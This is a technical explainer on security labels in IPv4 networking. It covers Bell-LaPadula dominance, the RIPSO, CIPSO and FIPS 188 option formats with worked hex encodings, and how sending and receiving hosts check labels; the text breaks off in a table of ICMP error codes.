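# Labeled networking between multilevel hosts: RIPSO, CIPSO and TSIX

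## Why labels have to cross the network

Labeled networking means sending a security label with data from one computer to another, so that the receiving computer can apply the same access rules as the sending one. It is used mostly in government and military networks that have no connection to the public Internet. A few companies use it too. *Common Architecture Label IPv6 Security Option (CALIPSO)* (StJohns, Atkinson and Thomas, 2009) mentions banks that use it to restrict information about mergers and acquisitions.

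On an ordinary computer, the owner of a file decides who may read it, and any program the owner runs can change that decision. Under mandatory access control, the operating system instead labels every file and running process, compares labels at each access, and prevents ordinary users and programs from changing the labels or the rules. A multilevel host is a computer trusted to hold data with different labels and keep it separate. Problems arise when two multilevel hosts have to exchange data.

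### Labels and the rules that use them

A sensitivity label combines a level with a set of categories. The levels are ordered from Unclassified up through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. Categories, which many systems call compartments, are unordered. Each marks a subject or a program, and access to one gives no access to any other. StJohns and colleagues use the example of a startup company with the categories FINANCE and R&D. Financial data about a new research project carry both categories, and a reader needs access to both.

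Comparing two labels comes down to one relation, dominance:

A dominates B if and only if level(A) ≥ level(B) and categories(A) ⊇ categories(B)

Secret {FINANCE} dominates plain Secret because the levels are equal and {FINANCE} includes plain Secret's empty category set. Secret {FINANCE} and Secret {R&D} are incomparable, meaning neither dominates the other, because neither category set includes the other. A higher level does not make up for a missing category. Top Secret with no categories does not dominate Confidential {FINANCE}, so someone with a Top Secret clearance but no finance access cannot open a Confidential finance memo.

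Two rules then govern every access. They come from Bell and LaPadula's 1973 model, which expressed the US government's policy for classified information mathematically.

- No reading up: a process may read an object only if the label of the process dominates the label of the object.
- No writing down: a process may write to an object only if the label of the object dominates the label of the process.

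Most people expect a security system to ban reading up. The ban on writing down is less obvious, but without it information leaks. A malicious or badly written Secret process could read a Secret file, which the rules allow, and copy it into an Unclassified file that anybody could read. With both rules in force, information can flow only to labels that dominate its own. To move it back down, a person with a special privilege must check the contents and relabel them by hand.

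Integrity labels record how reliable data is and govern who may modify it. *Security Label Framework for the Internet* (Housley, 1993) found no standardized protocol that carried such labels. The IPv4 options described below carry sensitivity labels.

### A Secret file on its way to a second host

Two multilevel hosts, A and B, are connected by one cable. A process on A with the label Secret {R&D} opens a file with the same label and sends the contents to B. The file's label is stored in A's file system, and the process's label in A's kernel memory. Neither is in the bytes of the file; in Housley's terms, the label is an attribute of the data, not part of it. The packet that reaches the network card has a source address, a destination address, a length and some contents, but no information about sensitivity unless A adds it.

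B now holds a packet and runs several processes that might receive it, including one labeled Secret {R&D} and another labeled Unclassified. Each of B's rules compares two labels, but B has only the process's label, so it has to assume a label for the packet or refuse to deliver it.

If B guesses Unclassified, the Unclassified process gets a Secret file, and B detects no violation because the label comparison succeeds. If B guesses Top Secret with every category, the intended reader cannot open the file until someone with the downgrade privilege reviews it. In *Recommendations on Filtering of IPv4 Packets Containing IPv4 Options*, Gont, Atkinson and Pignataro (2014) describe both errors as results of a router or firewall stripping a label in transit, and they treat the overcautious one as a problem too. They consider it more likely, however, that the receiver will drop the packet.

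Sending is a kind of writing, so A should send only to a destination whose label dominates Secret {R&D}, but A cannot determine that label from a network address.

Housley concluded that data stays protected across a network only if every system on the network enforces the model and the protocols transfer the label with the data. Each operating system may keep labels in its own internal format, but the hosts need a common format on the wire and the same interpretation of the values. Something also has to bind the label to the data, or a packet could arrive with a label that belongs to different contents.

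### Single-level hosts and implicit labels

Most computers are single-level hosts. An ordinary operating system has no labels on its files and no code to compare them, so administrators have to treat everything on the machine as having one label. If the data vary in sensitivity, that label has to be high enough for the most sensitive item, so a machine with one Secret document and a thousand public ones has to be treated as Secret. Security people call this arrangement "system high".

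If a machine cannot guarantee that it keeps data of different sensitivities separate, the only safe assumption is that anything it sends might contain the most sensitive data on it. Housley gives the example of poor buffer management, where a program appends highly sensitive data to a message that was otherwise fit for public release. Nobody could have predicted this by looking at the public document.

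Single-level hosts have one advantage on a network, since their packets often don't need an explicit label. An explicit label consists of bits in the packet, while an implicit label is inferred by the receiver from something else. Housley lists several possible sources: the physical port a packet arrived through, the source address, and the choice of cryptographic key. If every machine on a subnetwork runs at Secret, the administrator of B can configure the port facing that subnetwork so that B treats every unlabeled packet from it as Secret. Kent (1991), in *U.S. Department of Defense Security Options for the Internet Protocol*, specified this setting, with one implicit label per port.

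An implicit label is reliable only if all data arriving by one route have the same sensitivity. This assumption fails when a multilevel host on the subnetwork sends data at several labels. One solution is to keep implicit labels but have the two hosts open a separate connection for each label, each with its own encryption key, so that the key identifies the label. The hosts agree on the label once, at the start of the connection, and later packets need no space for it.

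When engineers first developed IPv6, the successor to IPv4, they expected its encryption and authentication features to make labels in packets unnecessary. StJohns and colleagues still recommend those features where they are practical. But some programs, such as distributed file systems, send transactions with different labels over a single session. A label fixed at the start of the session would be wrong for some of the traffic, so each packet has to carry its own. Routers that enforce the rules also need a label in each packet, because they decide packet by packet what to forward.

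### Forty octets

An IPv4 packet begins with a header. Its fixed part takes 20 octets (an octet is eight bits) and holds the addresses, the total length and a few other fields. The fixed part may be followed by options, extra fields that a sender includes only when it needs them, and explicit labels are carried in these options.

The space for options is small because the header's length is stored in a four-bit field, counted in units of four octets. The largest number four bits can express is 15, so the header can be at most 15 × 4 = 60 octets long. The fixed part of the header takes up 20 octets, which leaves 40 for all the options in the packet.

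The original IPv4 specification, the RFC Editor's *Internet Protocol* (1981), also specifies that an option begins with one octet for its type and one for its length, followed by the data. In the type octet, the first bit is a "copied" flag, the next two bits give a class and the last five give a number. The security options have the types 130, 133 and 134, which in binary are 10000010, 10000101 and 10000110. The copied flag is on in all three, so a router that splits a large packet into fragments must repeat the option in every fragment. If the flag were off, only the first fragment would carry the label.

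IP options share at most 40 octets of header space. A label option's type and length fields take two of these, leaving at most 38 octets, or 304 bits. At one bit per category, that is enough for 304 categories at most, and fewer in practice because the option also needs room for the level and may have to share the space with other options. StJohns and colleagues report that this limit caused operational trouble for Compartmented Mode Workstations, the multilevel desktop machines that were the main users of packet labels. One specification defined many sub-options in response (the description fits CIPSO, the commercial option discussed below), which made it much harder to build routers that could enforce labels at full speed.

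### From RFC 791 to a withdrawn federal standard

Internet engineers publish their protocols in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). RFC 791, the 1981 specification of the Internet Protocol, already contained a security option, type 130. The option had a fixed length of 11 octets and held a security level, compartments, handling restrictions and a code for closed groups of users, all in Department of Defense terms. The compartment values were available only from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Later requirements for Internet hosts and routers made this version of the option obsolete.

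Its replacement, RFC 1038, came out in January 1988. St. Johns (1988), in *Draft Revised IP Security Option*, cut the levels to four, made the option variable in length, and added a second option, type 133, for any further information a registered authority might need. The purpose of the revision was to support a packet-encryption device called BLACKER. According to NIST's *Security Labels for Open Systems* (1990), Phil Mellinger of MITRE, a US research contractor, told a 1990 workshop that the BLACKER front end used the labels to make its access decisions. RFC 1038 required a single-level host above Unclassified to put its level on every packet. It allowed a multilevel host with a direct connection to an unclassified network to accept unlabeled packets and treat them as Unclassified.

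Kent's RFC 1108 replaced RFC 1038 in November 1991 and kept both option types, which are usually called RIPSO, for Revised IP Security Option. The RFC began on the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but the IETF's steering group later removed it, and the RFC Editor now lists it as Historic. Even so, Gont and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the basic option was probably more widely deployed then than when the RFC left the standards track, with all of that deployment in closed networks.

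RIPSO's weakness was instead that it belonged to the Department of Defense. Its extended option left each authority to define its own contents, so two federal agencies starting from the same RFC arrived at different layouts. At the 1990 workshop, C. Douglas Brown of Sandia National Laboratories presented the Department of Energy's layout for categories, which was close to one that MITRE was developing for the Defense Intelligence Agency but did not match it. Brown thought the two could become compatible if the Department of Energy swapped the order of two octets and the Defense Intelligence Agency assigned it a code.

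Computer makers were building multilevel operating systems for general sale, and a bank or a foreign ministry had little use for fields whose values a US defense agency administered. Gary Winiger of Sun Microsystems published a proposal for a Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO) at a workshop of the INTEROP 89 conference. The Trusted Systems Interoperability Group (TSIG), an association of vendors, developed the idea and took it to an IETF working group. Participants in the 1990 workshop wanted the TSIG work to enhance options 130 and 133, but CIPSO became a separate option, type 134.

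The most important version is the IETF's *Commercial IP Security Option (CIPSO 2.2)*, dated 16 July 1992. It was an Internet Draft, a working document valid for at most six months, and was marked to expire on 15 January 1993. Version 2.3 appeared that same month, but no RFC followed, and the IETF archive lists the 1992 text as expired. Vendors implemented the draft anyway. Gont and colleagues name IRIX, Solaris and Security-Enhanced Linux among the systems that support CIPSO, and they knew of no router that did.

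CIPSO did get a formal standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets computing standards for US federal agencies. NIST issued *Standard Security Label for Information Transfer* (1994) as Federal Information Processing Standard 188 on 6 September 1994, and it took effect on 1 March 1995. The standard covered sensitive but unclassified data, though other authorities could adapt it for classified systems. NIST numbered its label formats 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, skipping 3 and 4 to stay compatible with CIPSO.

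NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) withdrew FIPS 188 on 19 October 2015, on the general ground that all six were obsolete and out of step with current standards. NIST's *Proposed Withdrawal of Six Federal Information Processing Standards* (2015), published that January, gave the specific reason that other agencies now maintained the data standard and an executive order on controlled unclassified information had given responsibility for it to the National Archives. That reason fits FIPS 188 only loosely, because the standard was about encoding labels in network protocols and expressly excluded the marking of storage media and displays. After the withdrawal, federal agencies no longer had to comply, and CIPSO implementers were left with an expired draft and a withdrawn standard to work from. NIST had asked for public comments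 beforehand, but the only set it received was about a key-escrow standard in the same batch.

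## Writing the label into the packet

Host A has to send a file labeled Secret {R&D} and has at most 40 octets of option space for the label. A RIPSO option holds a level from a fixed American list and flags for the government authorities whose handling rules apply. A CIPSO option holds a number for the level, the categories in one of several notations, and a number identifying the agreement that defines how to read both. The octets below are in hexadecimal, with two digits per octet, so 82 is 130 in decimal and 86 is 134.

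### RIPSO's basic and extended options

The basic option, type 130, has four fields: the type, the length, one octet for the level, and one or more octets of flags. Kent gave the levels these codes:

| Level | Bits | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 00111101 | 3D |
| Secret | 01011010 | 5A |
| Confidential | 10010110 | 96 |
| Unclassified | 10101011 | AB |

Any two of the classification codes differ in at least four of their eight bits. Secret, for example, turns into Confidential only if exactly the first, second, fifth and sixth bits flip. If noise flips one, two or three bits, the result is not a legal code and the receiver treats the packet as an error. This protection greatly reduces the number of usable codes. Eight bits have 256 possible values, but at most 16 of them can all differ from each other by at least four bits. Kent's list has eight codes, four of them reserved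 for levels not yet named.

A program cannot rank the levels by comparing these codes as ordinary numbers. In decimal, the codes are 61, 90, 150 and 171 from Top Secret down to Unclassified, so the numbers rise as sensitivity falls, and the reserved codes do not follow even that order. Kent ranked the levels by their position in the list and ruled out range checks that rely on arithmetic alone.

The 1988 version of the option also used type number 130, but its codes were different. St. Johns encoded Top Secret as 11011110, which is not in Kent's list. A host built to the 1991 document therefore treats a Top Secret packet from a host built to the 1988 version as malformed and rejects it.

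After the level come the protection authority flags. The first seven bits of each octet stand for one authority each:

- bit 0 for GENSER, ordinary military traffic
- bit 1 for SIOP-ESI, the nuclear war plan
- bit 2 for SCI, the "sensitive compartmented information" of the intelligence agencies
- bit 3 for the National Security Agency
- bit 4 for the Department of Energy

Bits 5 and 6 were unassigned. The last bit of each octet is a continuation bit, set to 1 if another octet of flags follows and 0 if not. Five authorities need only one octet, but Kent required new implementations to handle at least two, enough for 14 authorities.

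Secret data under the SCI rules comes out as four octets:

```
82 04 5A 20
```

In the option 82 04 5A 20, 82 is the type, 04 is the total length and 5A is the code for Secret. The 20 is 00100000 in binary, with the SCI bit on and the continuation bit off. If the Defense Department later assigned the first bit of a second flag octet to a new authority, and the data also fell under that authority, the option would become 82 05 5A 21 80. The 20 changes to 21 because its continuation bit is now on. The flags can also be absent, so the shortest basic option has three octets, such as 82 03 AB for Unclassified.

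The SCI flag indicates to a router that the intelligence agencies' rules apply to the packet, but it does not identify the compartment. These flags are therefore not categories, though they are easy to mistake for them, and Kent excluded them from the Bell-LaPadula comparison. So the basic option can carry the "Secret" in host A's label but has no field for the "R&D".

The category must go in the extended option, type 133. A one-octet format code after the type and length identifies the layout of the rest of the option. A packet may have several extended options, but only if it also has a basic one. Kent's layout sets the top three bits of the length octet to zero, which limits each extended option to 31 octets, with 28 for the contents. He intended each format code to have its own published RFC, detailed enough for competing vendors to build interoperable versions. That RFC could omit the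 table matching codes to readable names if including it would have restricted the RFC's distribution. A vendor could therefore implement the basic option all at once but had to implement the extended option one format code at a time, and RFC 1108 itself does not show how to write a category.

### CIPSO's header and tags

CIPSO starts with six octets: the type (86), the length, and a 32-bit domain of interpretation (DOI). The DOI identifies a group of systems that have agreed on what the numbers in their labels mean. Zero is not a legal DOI, which leaves more than four billion possible groups. RIPSO's extended option had a single octet for its format codes, and the IETF considered that too small for commercial use.

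The label follows in a tag. CIPSO has three standard tag types for sensitivity labels, and all three begin with the same four one-octet fields: the tag type, the tag length, a padding octet that is always zero, and the level, from 0 to 255. The padding makes the categories start at an even position in the option, because many computers read data faster from even positions. An earlier option of odd length can undo this alignment.

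Any value of the level octet is legal, so the receiver cannot detect a single flipped bit from the octet alone, as it could with RIPSO. For example, one flipped bit changes level 5 (00000101) into level 4 (00000100). The IP header checksum catches such an error on the wire, but not one that occurs in the sender's memory before the sender computes the checksum.

The tags differ in how they write categories:

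| Tag type | Categories written as | Category numbers | Most it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bitmap | one bit for each | 0 to 239 | any combination |
| 2, list | two octets for each, in ascending order | 0 to 65,534 | 15 categories |
| 5, ranges | top and bottom of each range, two octets apiece, in descending order | 0 to 65,534 | 7 ranges |

All of these limits follow from the 40 octets. CIPSO's header takes 6 and the fixed part of the tag takes 4, leaving 30 for categories. That is room for 240 bits, 15 two-octet numbers, or seven four-octet ranges with two octets left over.

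The IETF draft limits tag 5 to seven ranges, but the two spare octets can hold an eighth if it reaches down to category 0. The sender may leave out the bottom of the last range if it is zero, which shortens that range to two octets and keeps the tag within the draft's own maximum length of 34 octets. A comment in the Linux kernel source code notes this and gives the maximum as eight ranges. A receiver that enforces the limit of seven could therefore reject a tag that is valid under the Linux limit.

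Tag types 3 and 4 were set aside for work in progress, so the standard tags are 1, 2 and 5. Tag types above 127 are private. A DOI's authority can define them as it likes, so a receiver needs both the DOI and the tag number to know how to read one. The IETF confined private tags to closed networks and required any system that supports private tags to also support at least one DOI that needs only the standard tags. The Linux kernel source has a private tag, number 128.

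### One label written three ways

Take a label in DOI 3 with level 5 and categories 0, 9 and 200. With the bitmap tag it looks like this:

```
86 24 00 00 00 03    type 134, length 36, DOI 3
01 1E 00 05          tag 1, length 30, padding, level 5
80 40                categories 0 and 9
00 (23 times)        categories 16 to 199, all absent
80                   category 200
```

Bits are numbered from the left. Category 0 is the first bit of the first octet, which gives 10000000, or hex 80. Category 9 is the second bit of the second octet, which gives 01000000, or hex 40. Since 200 is 25 times 8, category 200 is the first bit of the 26th octet, and the sender has to fill the 23 octets in between with zeros, which mark absent categories. The whole option takes 36 octets.

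The list tag avoids the zeros by writing the numbers out:

```
86 10 00 00 00 03    type 134, length 16, DOI 3
02 0A 00 05          tag 2, length 10, padding, level 5
00 00                category 0
00 09                category 9
00 C8                category 200
```

This takes 16 octets. The range tag falls in between, because each isolated category becomes a range with the same number at the top and the bottom:

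```
86 14 00 00 00 03    type 134, length 20, DOI 3
05 0E 00 05          tag 5, length 14, padding, level 5
00 C8 00 C8          categories 200 to 200
00 09 00 09          categories 9 to 9
00 00                category 0, bottom omitted
```

This option is 20 octets long. A sender may also write out the final zero, which makes the option 22 octets long. The sender then has to pad the options to 24 octets, because the IPv4 header grows in four-octet steps.

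These sizes matter most for small packets. A bare TCP acknowledgment, the packet a computer sends to confirm that data has arrived, is 40 octets long without options. The bitmap version of this label brings it to 76 octets, the list version to 56 and the range version to 60. The bitmap version also leaves four octets of option space, which the RIPSO option worked out above would fill exactly.

### The fixed form for routers

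A router that handles many packets works fastest when each field has a fixed position and size. The IETF defined a variant of tag 1 for such routers, in which the bitmap is always ten octets long, filled out with zeros where needed. Ten octets cover categories 0 to 79 and bring the whole option to 20 octets, so it needs no padding if it is the only option.

The example label cannot take this form because of category 200. Without that category, the ordinary bitmap tag needs 12 octets and the fixed form 20:

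```
86 0C 00 00 00 03  01 06 00 05  80 40
86 14 00 00 00 03  01 0E 00 05  80 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
```

The two lines express the same label, level 5 with categories 0 and 9. A list tag of 14 octets or a range tag of 16 or 18 octets would also express it, so there are at least five correct encodings. A firewall or host that compares the raw octets of two options will treat these encodings as different labels. It must decode both options and compare their levels and category sets.

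### A label that fits no standard tag

A label might have 16 categories, numbered 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 150, plus 300. Many multilevel systems sold in the 1990s could easily store it.

- The bitmap stops at category 239, and reaching category 300 would take 38 octets of bitmap alone.
- The list holds 15 categories. A sixteenth would bring the option to 42 octets, two more than the header has room for.
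- No two of the categories are next to each other, so the range tag would need 16 ranges, and it holds seven, or eight by Linux's count.

The sender also can't split the label, for example by putting 15 categories in one tag and the last in another, because CIPSO may appear only once in a packet and may contain only one tag of the sensitivity class. Under the IETF's rules, the system discards a packet whose label does not fit and returns an error, as it does when a label is out of range.

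Omitting or adding categories to shorten the option makes the label wrong. If the sender leaves out category 300, readers without access to that category can open the data. If the sender instead writes one range from 0 to 300, the option shrinks to 12 octets, but the label then includes 301 categories, and a reader cleared for only the correct 16 cannot open the data.

A denser code would fit this label, since there are about 2^212 ways to choose 16 categories out of 65,535 and 30 octets can represent 2^240 values. But the gain is small, because even a perfect code could not fit 19 arbitrary categories, and a router would need a lot of arithmetic to unpack it. Changing category 300 to a number below 240 is simpler, since the bitmap can then hold all 16.

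### Choosing a tag

The size of each option follows from three properties of the label. Let h be its highest category number, n the number of categories and r the number of unbroken ranges they form. For a label with at least one category:

- tag 1 takes 11 + h/8 octets, with h/8 rounded down, and works only if h is 239 or less;
- tag 2 takes 10 + 2n octets, and works only if n is 15 or less;
- tag 5 takes 10 + 4r octets, or two fewer if the lowest range reaches category 0, and works only if r is 7 or less, apart from Linux's eighth range.

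A label with a few high-numbered categories is shortest as a list. A label with every category from 0 to 199 would take 35 octets as a bitmap but takes 12 as a range, and it could not be written as a list. A run of two neighboring categories takes the same space as a list or a range, and a run of three or more is shorter as a range. A label with many scattered, low-numbered categories is shortest as a bitmap.

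Whether the receiver can read a tag often matters more than the tag's size. The IETF made only tag 1, the bitmap, compulsory. Every CIPSO system must be able to generate it in its ordinary form and receive it in both the ordinary and the fixed form. Tags 2 and 5 are optional, and by default a system rejects any packet with a tag type it doesn't recognize. Two products that follow the draft can therefore have only the bitmap in common. If a sender picks the 16-octet list for the example label because it is the shortest, the other host may reject every packet, even though it would have accepted the 36-octet bitmap.

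So the category numbers that a group of systems can rely on are 0 to 239, and many products of the period went well past that. Ross, Welke and colleagues (1995), in *Recommendations and a Plan of Action for Standardized Security Labeling*, a report for the Defense Information Systems Agency, listed the label capacity of the products then available. A few of their entries show the spread:

| Product | Levels | Categories | Fits in tag 1? |
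|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini BLACKER | 8 | 16 | yes, also in the fixed form |
| TIS Trusted Xenix | 255 | 64 | yes, also in the fixed form |
| Sun Trusted Solaris | 256 | 128 | yes |
| Amdahl UTS/MLS | 255 | 1,024 | only categories 0 to 239 |
| IBM MVS/ESA | 254 | 11,761 | only categories 0 to 239 |

One octet is enough for the levels of all these products. For the categories, Ross and colleagues concluded that a product with too few labels to communicate with other products would not be useful, and suggested considering a minimum capacity for all products. CIPSO's designers had in effect set a common maximum of 240 categories.

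An administrator who can choose the category numbers can avoid most of the trouble in advance. If the categories in everyday use have numbers below 80, packets can use the routers' fixed form. Keeping every category below 240 guarantees that any two compliant systems can at least parse each other's labels. Larger numbers are safe only after someone has checked that every system on the network supports tag 2 or tag 5.

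### FIPS 188 and the Common Security Label

NIST's Standard Security Label, the subject of FIPS 188, is so close to CIPSO that a packet can satisfy both. Its network-layer form has the same type number as CIPSO, 134, followed by a length octet, a four-octet identifier and a series of tags. The identifier is in the same position as CIPSO's DOI, but NIST named it the tag set name. Tags 1, 2 and 5 have the same layout as in CIPSO, including the octet of padding.

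One difference is the maximum length, which NIST set at 255 octets for the whole label. That leaves room for a bitmap of 245 octets, or 1,960 categories. According to Ross and colleagues, NIST developed the label for the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, a federal plan that used a different protocol family from the Internet's. The 40-octet limit still applies in an IPv4 header.

NIST also added two tags. Tag 6 is a bitmap for release markings, which work in the opposite direction from categories. A reader must have access to every category on a label, but needs to belong to only one of the groups to which the data is releasable. The bits are reversed as well, with 0 for a group that may have the data and 1 for a group that may not. Suppose an organization's Personnel Office is group 2 and nobody else may see a record. At level 0, the tag is

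```
06 05 00 00 DF
```

where DF is 11011111. If the first octet were 01 instead of 06, the same bits would demand access to categories 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The padding differs too. The sender fills out a category bitmap with zeros, so that unused positions add no requirements, and a release bitmap with ones, so that they admit nobody.

Tag 7 is a free-form tag for data such as time stamps and privacy marks, and its contents are defined by registration. In NIST's general description, every tag has a padding octet and a level after the length, but the diagram of tag 7 shows neither, and the stated maximum of 247 octets fits only if they are absent. A programmer who followed the general description would place the contents two octets too late.

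A CIPSO system that knows only the 1992 draft rejects both additional tags as unrecognized. Errors with the list and range tags can be harder to notice. CIPSO always requires the reader to have access to every category in a list. Under NIST's version, the registered meaning of the tag set determines whether tags 2 and 5 contain categories or release groups, so the same octets could require access to all of categories 0, 9 and 200 or membership in any one of release groups 0, 9 and 200. Nothing else in the option shows which document the sender was following. NIST also left out CIPSO's rule that the list must be in ascending order, so a label that lists 200 before 9 complies with FIPS 188 but violates the CIPSO draft.

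For application protocols such as electronic mail, NIST defined a second form of the label in ASN.1, a standard notation for describing data structures. This form replaces the four-octet identifier with an object identifier, a registered path of numbers such as 1.2.840.101.5. It sets no limit on category numbers or on how many categories a label may list, so the label with 16 scattered categories fits easily. One label can include several tag sets, for data that falls under more than one security policy, and software must skip tag sets until it finds one it recognizes. A CIPSO system, by contrast, discards a packet with an unknown tag unless an administrator has configured it otherwise.

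The Defense Department had its own version, the Common Security Label. Work on it began before NIST's, and the two groups coordinated their texts. Ross and colleagues found virtually no difference in syntax, except that the Common Security Label permitted one tag set per label where NIST permitted several, and it kept the CIPSO term "domain of interpretation". The difference in the number of tag sets disappears in an IP packet, because NIST's network-layer form has room for only one tag set name. *Common IP Security Option* (Sharp, 1993) also changed the "Commercial" in CIPSO to "Common", so the names are easy to confuse. By 1995 TSIG was working to add three more tags to the Defense Department's label, for authentication and digital signatures.

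## Checking labels at the sending and receiving hosts

Host A checks whether a labeled packet may go out before sending it, and host B checks whether to accept the packet when it arrives. Both checks use limits that an administrator has entered for each network port. A port here is a host's connection to a network, and Kent allowed it to be either a physical interface or a single IP address. It is unrelated to TCP port numbers.

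A port's limits usually match the range of levels on the network attached to it. If the machines on that network may hold data from level 2 to level 5, the port gets the same range. An administrator can also set a narrower range to keep out some of the network's traffic.

### The procedure in order

The sending host goes through four steps:

1. It takes the label of the process that is sending the data.
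2. It tests the label against the range of the port the packet will leave through.
3. It tests the label against the range of the destination host.
4. If the label passes, the host translates it into the numbers used by the port's or destination's domain of interpretation, writes the option and sends the packet. If not, it discards the packet.

The IETF required only the port test for CIPSO. Vendors added the destination test, and their systems keep a table of other hosts and their permitted labels. According to Oracle's documentation, Sun Microsystems' multilevel operating system Trusted Solaris 8 also tests the label against the limits of the route or its first gateway. SGI's Trusted IRIX required table entries for both the destination and the next machine on the route. A new computer on such a network is unreachable until somebody adds it to the table or a wildcard entry covers its address.

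The receiving host has three steps:

1. It finds the option and checks that it is well formed.
2. It tests the label against the range of the port and of the host as a whole.
3. It compares the label with that of the process that is to receive the data.

For example, the Linux kernel's first step is to check that the option has at least eight octets, that its domain of interpretation is known and permits the tag type, and that the tag fits inside the option. The kernel then checks that the level and categories have local equivalents, though an administrator can disable this last check for the bitmap tag. According to a comment in the code, a later stage repeats this check anyway, and the CIPSO draft never specifies exactly what to validate. If a check fails, the kernel records which octet was at fault.

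The third step is stricter than the rule against reading up, which requires only that the receiver's label dominate the packet's. Sun Microsystems' *tnet.c* (2009), a file from the OpenSolaris kernel, normally accepts a packet from a labeled sender only if the packet's label equals the receiver's. The two Bell-LaPadula rules together also require equal labels for any two-way connection. If a level 4 process sends data to a level 5 process, the data can flow up, but the rules forbid TCP's acknowledgments from flowing back down. Traffic can go both ways only if each label dominates the other, which makes them equal. Server programs with a special privilege can bypass this restriction.

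### A permitted level with a forbidden category

Suppose the range of host B's port has a minimum of level 2 with no categories, written (2, {}), and a maximum of level 5 with categories 0 and 9, written (5, {0, 9}). StJohns and colleagues defined "within range" for CALIPSO, the IPv6 label option, and their definition also works here. The label and both ends of the range must belong to the same domain of interpretation. The label's level must lie between the minimum and maximum levels. Its category set must include every category of the minimum and none that the maximum lacks.

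| Label | Level between 2 and 5? | Categories within {0, 9}? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, {9}) | yes | yes | accept |
| (5, {0, 9, 200}) | yes | no, 200 is outside | refuse |
| (3, {200}) | yes | no, 200 is outside | refuse |
| (1, {9}) | no | yes | refuse |

The second label is the one encoded three ways earlier. B is approved to hold data at the label's level and in two of its three categories, but not in category 200.

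This port accepts 16 labels, since each of four levels can go with any of four category sets: none, {0}, {9} or both. If the administrator changes the minimum to (2, {9}), the number falls to eight, because every packet must then have category 9. A packet must have every category in the minimum and may have others only if they are in the maximum. An administrator who treats the minimum as just a level can easily set it wrongly by adding unnecessary categories.

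In the CIPSO draft, the IETF told hosts to reject incoming labels "greater than" the maximum or "less than" the minimum, but did not define either phrase for labels with categories. Under dominance, (3, {200}) is neither greater than the maximum (5, {0, 9}) nor less than the minimum (2, {}), so a programmer who followed the wording literally would accept it. The draft's rule for outgoing packets requires minimum ≤ label ≤ maximum, which blocks the same label. StJohns and colleagues fixed the incoming rule in 2009 by spelling out the whole test.

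### RIPSO's lists and CIPSO's ranges

RIPSO's levels also have a minimum and a maximum, but its protection authority flags do not, because no authority ranks above another. Kent instead had administrators list every permitted combination of flags, with separate lists for incoming and outgoing packets. Each list must have room for at least 256 combinations. That is more than enough for the five authorities assigned in 1991, which can form only 32, but the 14 flags that an implementation must handle could form 16,384.

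Typing in bit patterns invites mistakes, and Kent suggested a shorthand:

```
COMB(GENSER,NSA,SCI)+COMB(SIOP-ESI,NSA,SCI)
```

This permits any mixture of GENSER, NSA and SCI, or any mixture of NSA, SCI and SIOP-ESI, but never GENSER and SIOP-ESI together. A CIPSO range cannot express that restriction. If its maximum includes two categories, the port must accept each category alone and both together, unless the minimum requires one of them.

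RIPSO and CIPSO hosts also treat incoming packets with low labels differently. A RIPSO host checks an incoming level only against the port's maximum, and applies the minimum only to outgoing packets. If the port is set to Secret through Top Secret, the host accepts an Unclassified packet, which is consistent with the rule against reading up. A CIPSO host must reject any label below its minimum, so with the same range it discards an Unclassified packet. The difference matters mostly for one-way traffic, because the RIPSO host can't send an Unclassified reply through that port.

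CIPSO gives vendors some freedom in how they check incoming packets. The IETF defined the port limits for outgoing packets and required incoming labels to be compared with them only "if appropriate", though it added that many security policies may require the check in both directions. A host with several ports can therefore comply while checking incoming packets only against the range for the whole host. A host with a single label has one parameter, that label, and must refuse every packet whose label is not equivalent to it.

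Products sold as supporting RIPSO did not all follow Kent's rules. Process Software's *IP Security Option*, a chapter of the manual for its TCPware networking software, describes a minimum as well as a maximum level for incoming packets. A TCPware line set to Secret therefore refuses the Unclassified packet that Kent's procedure would accept. Trusted Solaris 8 supported only a fixed RIPSO label chosen by the administrator, and Oracle acknowledges that this falls short of the RFC. An administrator could therefore enter the same levels on each of these systems and get different results.

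### Packets that arrive without a label

Kent gave each port two switches, one to require labels on incoming packets and one to require them on outgoing packets. If labels are optional on incoming packets, the port's implicit label applies to any that arrive without one. If labels are optional on outgoing packets, Kent recommended sending packets unlabeled by default, because few systems on unclassified networks used the option.

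The sender then has to discover which destinations require labels. If host A sends an unlabeled packet to host B, which requires labels, B discards the packet and returns a "missing option" error. A records in a cache that B requires labels and adds them to later packets. Kent did not specify which part of the software should keep this cache or how long entries should last, though he suggested a timer. The scheme loses at least one packet for each new destination, and it fails if B's local policy forbids error messages, because A gets no notice that the label was missing.

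Kent also advised that a port allowed to send unlabeled packets should accept them. Otherwise a host might send an unlabeled request and then discard the unlabeled answer.

A CIPSO port either requires labels or has one label assigned to it for all unlabeled packets, with no such learning step. In TCPware, this assigned label, called the implicit label, must fall within the port's range. Process Software gives the example of a line that accepts only Secret packets. If the administrator leaves the implicit label at its default of Unclassified, the line refuses every unlabeled packet. Changing the implicit label to Secret makes the line accept them all.

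Multilevel operating systems can also look up the implicit label by source address, but they differ in whether the host's entry or the network interface's default label takes precedence. Trusted IRIX uses the interface's default if there is one, and otherwise the host's entry. Trusted Solaris 8 checks the host's entry first, then the interface's default. If an ordinary PC has a host entry of Confidential and sits on an interface with a default of Secret, Trusted IRIX labels its packets Secret and Trusted Solaris 8 labels them Confidential.

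An unlabeled packet is more suspicious when it comes from a host that normally labels its packets. Sun Microsystems' code assigns such a packet the highest label in that host's range and delivers it only to programs with a special setting. According to a comment in the code, these packets are probably key-exchange traffic for encryption, which travels outside the labeled connections. The code exempts a few housekeeping messages from labeling, such as those that routers use to announce themselves.

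### Why a refusal looks like silence

Hosts report delivery problems through the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), whose messages carry a type, a code and sometimes a pointer to the faulty part of the packet. RIPSO and CIPSO use nearly the same messages but label them differently:

| Fault or field | RIPSO | CIPSO |
|---|---|---|
| Required label missing | type 12, code 1, pointer 130 | type 12, code 1, pointer 134 |
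| Option malformed or not recognized | type 12, code 0, pointer to the option | type 12, code 0, pointer to the field |
| Label out of range | type 3, code 9 or 10 | type 3, code 9 or 10 |
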